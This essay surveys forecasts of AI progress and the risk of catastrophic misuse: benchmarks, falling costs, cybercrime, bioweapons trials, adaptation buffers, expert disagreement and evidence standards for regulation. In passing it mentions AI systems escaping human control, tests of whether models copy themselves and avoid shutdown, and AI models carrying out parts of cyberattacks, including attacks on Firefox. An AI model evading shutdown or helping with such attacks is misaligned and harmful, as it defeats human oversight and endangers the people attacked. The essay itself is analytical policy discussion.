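Sceptics reply that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Epoch AI, which maintains the capabilities index. Its researcher Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

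A benchmark task usually comes with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check, so developers can train models on thousands of such tasks with reinforcement learning. Employees often have to work out what a colleague wants, notice that a source is unreliable, or decide when work is good enough, and these skills are harder to score. Benchmark scores could therefore rise faster than usefulness. The gap between biology tests and laboratory results is an example, as are the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* that strong models sometimes get wrong.

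But a gap between scores and useful work doesn't mean that progress has slowed, because a model can fall short of an employee and still be much closer than the models of a year earlier. Hong's test compares models with a fixed standard at a single time, so it can't show how fast they are approaching that standard. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on real research tasks in seven months, which is hard to explain if only benchmark scores were improving. The sceptics have a good case against treating a score of 97.6% as mastery of mathematics or of a job, but they don't have a measure on which capability has clearly stopped growing.

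### New forecasts and how to check them

Some well-known forecasters have become more confident. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). He roughly means an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, a much lower bar than outperforming every expert. Legg works for a company that is trying to build such a system, but the short deadline will make his forecast unusually easy to judge.

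Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast on 13 November, mainly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Fast progress in mathematics plausibly suggests fast progress in AI research, since both involve hard technical problems and computers can check large parts of the work in both. It is weaker evidence about fields where feedback is slow or depends on physical experiments, so Patel's date of 2030 for every field is harder to support than his forecast about AI research. Pachocki is more cautious about timing, and says only that a similarly rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

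A slowdown could already be starting without showing up in the figures, because Fable 5.2 scored so far above the trend on the Epoch index. If the record rose by only 6 points over the next year, the pace before reasoning models, it would reach 180 in November 2027. The recent trend of 14 points a year would put it at about 182. Individual records often land several points from the trend line, so a gap that small would not clearly show a slowdown.

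## Would slower progress make catastrophic misuse unlikely?

Slower progress would probably reduce the danger of catastrophic misuse, but it wouldn't remove it. Attackers can also use existing models, which can become cheaper and easier to get even if the best models stop improving. Someone can therefore doubt scaling and still take the warnings about misuse seriously.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

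In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely an AI-related catastrophe would be under different scenarios for the years to 2030. If progress is slow, AI becomes a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. The median expert gave these answers:

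| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold. That fits 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is about 12. A small change in the median expert's answer for 2030, from 0.08% to 0.2%, would have made that ratio five as well.

The scenarios specify the pace of progress only until 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could still advance quickly in the 2030s, and the 1% estimate for 2050 includes that possibility. An expert who thinks scaling has failed for good might give a lower estimate.

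Without assuming either scenario, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If one person held all these views and considered only the two scenarios, both numbers would imply about a 25% chance of rapid progress. This is only a rough guide, because the answers are medians from a group. Someone who accepted the panel's estimates for each scenario but ruled out rapid progress would only halve the risk by 2050, from 2% to 1%. Someone who thought rapid progress 75% likely would raise it to 4%.

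The panel may have given rapid progress too little weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. That record is weak evidence about whether the panel is right about the danger at a given pace.

These forecasts are judgments, and they aren't only about misuse. The question also covers unintended catastrophes, such as one caused by AI systems that escape human control. An attack that killed ten million people would be far too small to count.

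### Cybercrime under the same scenarios

The panel also forecast a smaller harm that people can count. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The median expert expected these losses in later years:

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
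| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Losses are forecast to more than double by 2031 even if progress is slow, and slow progress would prevent only about half of the increase. Many forecasters expected deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the losses, and existing models can already produce both. Neither forecast is especially alarming compared with the recent trend. If losses kept growing as they did from 2022 to 2025, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031.

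The $6 billion gap in the 2026 figures is odd because the year was almost half over when the panel answered, and faster progress in the remaining months could hardly add that much. Some experts may have reasoned that if rapid progress is coming, AI is already more useful to criminals than it seems. If so, part of the 2031 gap also reflects what they inferred about AI today, and deliberately slowing AI down would prevent less crime than the table suggests.

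### Why a given ability keeps getting cheaper

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

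At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. Each of GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000. If the cost of hacking fell at the same rate, $100,000 would pay for 100 such attacks now and almost 17,000 in two years.

Hacking may not follow the trend, since none of the five tests measures it. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold on games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate, 5- to 10-fold a year. Even if prices fell only fivefold a year, the $1,000 task would cost $40 after two years.

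Prices would probably fall more slowly if the best models stopped improving. Roodman and Bye found that the price of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If models stopped reaching new scores, all scores would eventually be old ones, so the rate should move closer to 4.7-fold. At that rate, the $1,000 task would still cost less than $10 in three years.

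Cheaper AI helps a hacker who attacks thousands of targets or a government that reads everyone's messages. It matters less to a bioterrorist, who needs a laboratory and a few months of advice, because AI is not the main expense. The greater concern in biology is that once an ability is cheap enough to run at home, people no longer need a company's service to use it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

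### The access effect and the performance effect

Training a model to a given standard also gets cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the example of a program that recognises objects in photographs with 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing power of chips per dollar doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computing power needed every nine months. Together, those trends imply a 160-fold fall in cost over four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

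Pilz and colleagues distinguish two results of this trend. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to train a model of a given standard. The *performance effect* is that the same budget buys a better model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model with some dangerous ability would cost $1 billion today, and that the cost falls tenfold a year. A company with $100 million could afford to train it after one year, a start-up with $1 million after three, and a hobbyist with $1,000 after six. But by then, the company could use its $100 million to train a model that would cost $100 trillion today.

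The performance effect helps defenders because the richest developers usually discover a dangerous ability first and stay ahead of those who acquire it later. The leaders can warn governments and use their better models to build defences. But if AI reaches a performance ceiling, extra money gains richer developers little while everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since.

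A plateau could therefore leave attackers with models nearly as good as the defenders', but it would also mean that no new dangerous abilities appeared. Whether the world would be safer depends on what models can do by then. A plateau is good news if they can't yet guide a novice through the laboratory work. If they already can, many more people would gain that ability while the defenders lose their lead.

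Some biological tools are an exception to this pattern because they need little computing power. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold took about a thousandth as much computing power to train as OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from the same period. A small group could be the first to develop a dangerous biological tool, and slower progress in the largest language models might not delay it much.

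### How much time defenders get

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments should use this time to prepare, because they can't keep a given ability out of terrorists' hands indefinitely. Restricting the very best models is fairly practical, since few organisations can afford the computers to train them, but a fixed ability gets harder to restrict every year as the cost of reproducing it falls.

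Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and factories, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also compares AI with nuclear weapons. It accepts that AI can be misused, but argues that controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly and worked at all only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a scarce physical material.

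During the buffer, governments could require checks on DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, and help power companies improve their computer security. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by having developers modestly delay the open release of new abilities and by forecasting earlier which abilities are coming. If a defence takes three years to build and the buffer lasts one year, work has to start two years before the ability exists.

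Slower progress would lengthen the buffer if the developers of open models slowed down along with the leading companies. If the pace on Epoch AI's index fell from 14 points a year to 6 for both, a gap in ability that now lasts four months would last about nine. If only the leading companies slowed down, the others would catch up and the buffer would shrink. A slowdown also can't restore the buffer for an ability that has already spread.

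Toner thinks adaptation could fail if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. In that case, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Many on the forecasting panel similarly thought faster progress was more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one.

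Extra time helps only if people use it to take precautions. According to MIT Sloan, the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks without new precautions, but for only five with them. These are again opinions, but the experts evidently thought precautions could make a large difference even if the pace of AI didn't change.

### Why better models may not bring more danger

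Someone can expect rapid progress and still think catastrophic misuse unlikely, because more computing power doesn't give an attacker materials, hands-on skill or a wish to kill. Bengio and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030, and even in the fastest, AI mostly remains worse than people at physical tasks. They make an exception for systems built for one task, which could include laboratory robots.

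This argument depends heavily on skill remaining scarce. If AI enabled everyone to make the virus, while intent and the other barriers stayed the same, Righetti's central estimates for lone attackers imply an epidemic about every seven years. With a tenth as many people willing to try, there would be one every 70 years. So by those estimates, if AI could fully replace training, the barriers outside the laboratory would not keep the risk low unless willing attackers are much rarer than Righetti thinks or society builds stronger defences.

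Defenders also gain from better models, and most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic's Project Glasswing helped defenders use the company's Mythos model to find flaws in software. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that major organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Companies can then fix the flaws, though attackers can learn from the fixes, as the Firefox test showed.

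Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share of US adults affected by cyber incidents. But three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals would reveal little about attacks on a power grid or a hospital.

However, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of publicly reported attacks, lists 27 attacks in 2024 in which attackers used AI or probably did, 80 in 2025, and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. Security firms may be looking harder for signs of AI than they used to, which would inflate the trend. Attackers are probably using AI more, but that alone doesn't show that they are doing more damage.

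### Four combinations of belief

Beliefs about scaling and misuse can go together in four ways, and different evidence would support each:

| Belief | Reasoning | Evidence that would count for it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows, catastrophic misuse is likely | Existing models are good enough, and more people will get them without safeguards. | Novices with today's models do far better in a laboratory than novices with the internet. Prices keep falling after the best scores stop rising. |
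| Progress slows, catastrophic misuse is unlikely | AI can't replace training, and it won't improve enough to do so. | The best scores barely rise for a year or two on tests that still have room for improvement. Large trials with the latest models find little uplift. |
| Progress continues, catastrophic misuse is likely | New abilities spread faster than society can prepare for them. | Uplift grows from one trial to the next. Open models gain dangerous abilities before DNA screening and other defences are in place. |
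| Progress continues, catastrophic misuse is unlikely | Skill, materials and intent remain scarce, and defenders benefit too. | Benchmark scores keep rising but novices' results in the laboratory don't. DNA suppliers refuse nearly all dangerous test orders. Damage from cyberattacks stays flat as models improve. |

The first two beliefs are about a slowdown that the main measures of AI's abilities don't yet show. But researchers could already test whether the danger can grow without better models. They could repeat the Active Site trial with three groups of novices: one with the internet alone, one with the original models from 2025 and one with the newest models.

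If the group with the 2025 models now clearly beat the internet group, the most likely explanation would be that people had become better at using AI, which would mean the danger could grow even if AI progress plateaued. If only the newest models helped, the pace of progress would matter more. If neither group beat the internet group in a large enough trial, that would support people who think AI can't easily replace laboratory training, whatever they expect from scaling.

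## Why does shared evidence not end the disagreement?

A new laboratory trial would change some experts' estimates of the danger, but probably wouldn't bring them into agreement. The first Active Site trial surprised most of the people who had tried to predict its result, and they still disagreed afterwards, having started from very different estimates of the risk. Experts also disagree about who should have to prove what, and some of the most important evidence is secret.

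### How forecasters reacted to the trial

Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues gave the forecasters the trial's results and asked them again about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The trial tested novices, so a forecaster who mainly fears trained biologists or laboratory accidents had little reason to change their estimate. Someone who had expected almost no novice to succeed without AI might reasonably have raised theirs after learning that 6.6% did. News from those three months could also have affected the estimates.

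The estimates ended up closer together. But the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

The forecasters thought a different result would matter more. If a repeat study with newer models found that 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of the internet group, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. That estimate would be 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded and 0.3% if only 5% did. Ten times as many successful novices would therefore raise the estimated risk only about fourfold, which makes sense if novices' laboratory skill is just one part of the danger.

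### Why the same study leaves people apart

Experts can accept the same evidence and still disagree because they started with different beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, they should multiply their earlier odds by a number that reflects the strength of the evidence. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.01% and another at 1%, and both accept that a new study halves the odds. Their estimates fall to about 0.005% and 0.5%. The gap in percentage points halves, but the second expert's estimate is still about 100 times the first's.

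The study could even sharpen their disagreement about policy. Suppose that the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and that a rule costing $1 billion a year would prevent it:

| | Calmer expert | More worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk before the study | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected yearly benefit of the rule | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Yearly risk after the study | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| Expected yearly benefit of the rule | $500 million | $50 billion |

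Before the study, the calmer expert thought the rule's benefits slightly outweighed its drawbacks, but now opposes it. The more worried expert still thinks the benefits far outweigh the drawbacks.

Seven such studies would lower the more worried expert's estimate below 0.01%, where the calmer expert started, but the calmer expert's estimate would have fallen too, and the two would still be 100-fold apart. Only overwhelming evidence would make them agree. If they learned something that multiplied the odds of a catastrophe by a million, both would think it at least 99% likely. With a biological attack, evidence that strong might not arrive until the attack was under way.

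*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a theorem by Robert Aumann that rational people who start with the same beliefs and know one another's current estimates must end up agreeing. But experts on AI misuse start with different beliefs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

Experts have few past biological attacks to use as a common starting point. Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that researchers can study a huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks, but fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. This makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people from carrying out biological attacks.

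Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of 20 known biological attackers failed because they lacked knowledge. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, so experts could hold very different views that all fit the evidence. If 5,000 of 20,000 hackers had failed for that reason, the plausible range would be about 24% to 26%. Even then, experts could disagree about whether the recorded cases were typical.

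### Eight weeks of argument

Discussion doesn't close the gap much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 paper *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a study that brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and everyone in the worried group was an expert in a relevant field. They spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, making forecasts and debating whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a practically permanent collapse. The study is therefore only indirectly about misuse.

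The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

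No single question could be expected to do much better, because people's estimates already reflect what they expect to learn. Someone who fully expected reassuring news would already be less worried. The institute gives the example of a worried participant whose estimate is 25%. This person sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If the event didn't happen, the estimate would rise to 29.7%. The average of those two numbers, weighted by their probabilities, is 25%.

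Much of the disagreement came from broader views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

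The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so other experts might converge more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these scholars could test their disagreement with new studies, which is hardly possible for a catastrophe in 2100.

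Many of the sceptics still thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warrants the same policy response as a 25% chance. So people can agree that a danger deserves action while disagreeing greatly about how likely it is.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, a lot depends on what governments do by default. Some experts want evidence of marginal risk before governments restrict AI. Others think waiting for that evidence is unsafe when the harm would be irreversible.

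*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a broad coalition behind the first view. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit to strong measures.

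There is a good case for this. A government that restricted useful technologies whenever it couldn't rule out a danger would restrict nearly everything, and the burden would fall on people who have done nothing wrong.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards some risks and away from others. Companies choose what to publish, and researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure. A good safety record also shows little about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If each launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still have been 39%.

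They also compare the demand for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, but no comparable body of evidence connects AI to biological attacks. The comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for proof, but it does not show that those who demand proof about AI are doing so.

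Casper and colleagues' most useful idea is to set different standards of proof for different kinds of rules. A *substantive* rule limits what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. A *process* rule covers how they work, such as a requirement to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, from protection for whistleblowers to independent risk assessments.

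The claim that the cost of extra paperwork is practically negligible seems too optimistic. A large company can easily afford a compliance team, but a university group that releases an open model may not be able to. Some of the measures, such as monitoring after release, work poorly for open models, and reporting rules alone wouldn't stop a dangerous release.

The two sides argue about proof, but they recommend similar policies. In 2025, Bommasani and most of the same co-authors published an expanded version of their argument, which recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers. These recommendations closely resemble Casper and colleagues' list. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether to restrict models before such measures produce evidence.

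### Anthropic's decision to act without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models, although it had "not yet determined" that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company's policy requires such protections unless it can show that a model is far enough below a danger threshold. According to Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, Jared Kaplan told Time that Anthropic thought the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", but did not claim to know that it was risky.

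The company added programs that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found the model was below the threshold.

The Active Site trial began the following month, but its results don't settle whether Anthropic was right. A sceptic can point out that novices gained no clear advantage. A defender can reply that the trial had a wide margin of error and included no trained biologists. Both are right about the trial. They disagree about what a company should do when a danger is possible but unproven.

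In his account of the trial for METR, Righetti gives a practical reason for acting early. Screening programs probably take teams of engineers months to build, so a company that starts building them only after a trial has shown danger may have to delay a release or go ahead without them. Using them early also lets a company reduce how many legitimate questions the programs block.

This reasoning supports preparing safeguards more strongly than it supports banning a model. Anthropic could remove a screening program within days if it proved unnecessary, but nobody can undo an open release. People who worry about irreversible harm therefore want more proof of safety before a model is released openly.

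### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case against restricting access is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI will change the world gradually and under human control, as electricity and the internet did. They doubt that experts will ever agree about the risks, because the two camps differ in their worldviews and in what they accept as evidence.

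Narayanan and Kapoor also reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. They argue that there are neither enough similar past events nor a precise model to base an estimate on. An insurer, by contrast, can work out the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, another survey of forecasters should not change anyone's mind. But a government still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and it can hardly do that without some view of how likely a catastrophe is.

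They would avoid this problem by choosing policies that help whichever side is right. They prefer *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to *nonproliferation*, which limits who can obtain powerful AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rely on email filters and secure browsers to stop the fraud. They accept that bioweapons are a real risk, but would concentrate on controlling dangerous materials and screening DNA orders.

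They also argue that restrictions create dangers of their own by concentrating power in a few companies and leaving society badly prepared if someone steals a model's weights.

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson called the essay one of the wisest pieces about AI, but asked what would happen if it was wrong (Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). He worried that AI develops abilities its makers don't foresee, and thought this could justify extraordinary government action.

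Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs, not to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. The danger of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Like Helen Toner, they accepted that brief restrictions could give defenders time, but they thought governments would need ever more intrusive powers to hold back dangerous abilities for longer.

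They think a measure needs stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. These tests are reasonable for restrictions on speech or trade, but they are harder to apply to an epidemic, because a very large number of people could die while a government waits for demonstrated harm.

Resilience also works only if somebody builds it, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have neglected it. DNA screening is an example. President Biden ordered federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. According to Transformer, President Trump cancelled that order before the rule took effect and issued a broader one, but the government missed the deadline for a new screening system. In early 2026, two senators introduced a bill to make screening compulsory.

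Other critics reject the idea that AI is normal. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects, among other things, that Narayanan and Kapoor label some risks "speculative" and then give them low priority. This criticism matters less for misuse, because Narayanan and Kapoor apply the label to AI systems that act against their users' intentions, not to bioterrorism. *Prospect*'s *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) makes a broader objection, calling AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet.

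People can also reach the same policy from opposite premises. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right precisely because AI is so unusual, since the West can't safely slow down its defences while its adversaries speed up. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three members of the opposing camp. The second Knight essay lists transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as measures both camps support.

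### Evidence that only some experts can see

Experts can't respond to the same evidence if some of it is secret. Security agencies restrict information about people who have tried to make biological weapons. According to Transformer, Anthropic acknowledged in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 that it has only a limited understanding of who the attackers might be and what they would need, partly because of these restrictions. A company may therefore not know how much its model's test scores matter.

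Companies also keep evidence from the public. A detailed account of how a model helped someone plan an attack could help an attacker, so some of this secrecy is justified. But secrecy can also hide weak tests or embarrassing failures, and outsiders can't easily tell why a company has withheld something. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against describing dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. Some evidence may therefore never be written down.

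Independent reviewers can examine confidential evidence, as METR did at Anthropic, but people who already distrust the reviewers are unlikely to change their minds.

### Who gains from each conclusion

Critics accuse both sides of arguing for whatever benefits them. Rules against open models would weaken some competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta and many start-ups have built products or reputations on open models, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back companies that new rules might burden.

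Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 researchers who called for a high standard of evidence in a 2024 article had undisclosed ties to companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, and the 2025 version listed company ties. The researchers should have disclosed these ties from the start, because readers might have judged the article differently. But the ties don't make the argument wrong, and the other 12 researchers signed it too.

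In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of protection by the time a model reached the third. According to the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without publicly defining the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The episode shows that a company can rewrite its own promises, which is a good argument for not relying on them, but it isn't evidence about whether AI can help people make weapons.

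Financial interests matter most when a company can choose which results to publish. If 20 teams test for an effect that doesn't exist, using the usual 5% threshold, on average one will find a statistically significant result by chance. A company that published only that result could mislead people without stating anything false. Registering a trial in advance, as Active Site did, makes this much harder.

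Claims that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. For example, Anthropic admitted that its safeguards did little to stop the venom and toxin researchers, and Peppin and colleagues, some of whom worked for AI developers, warned against dismissing AI-enabled biological harm.
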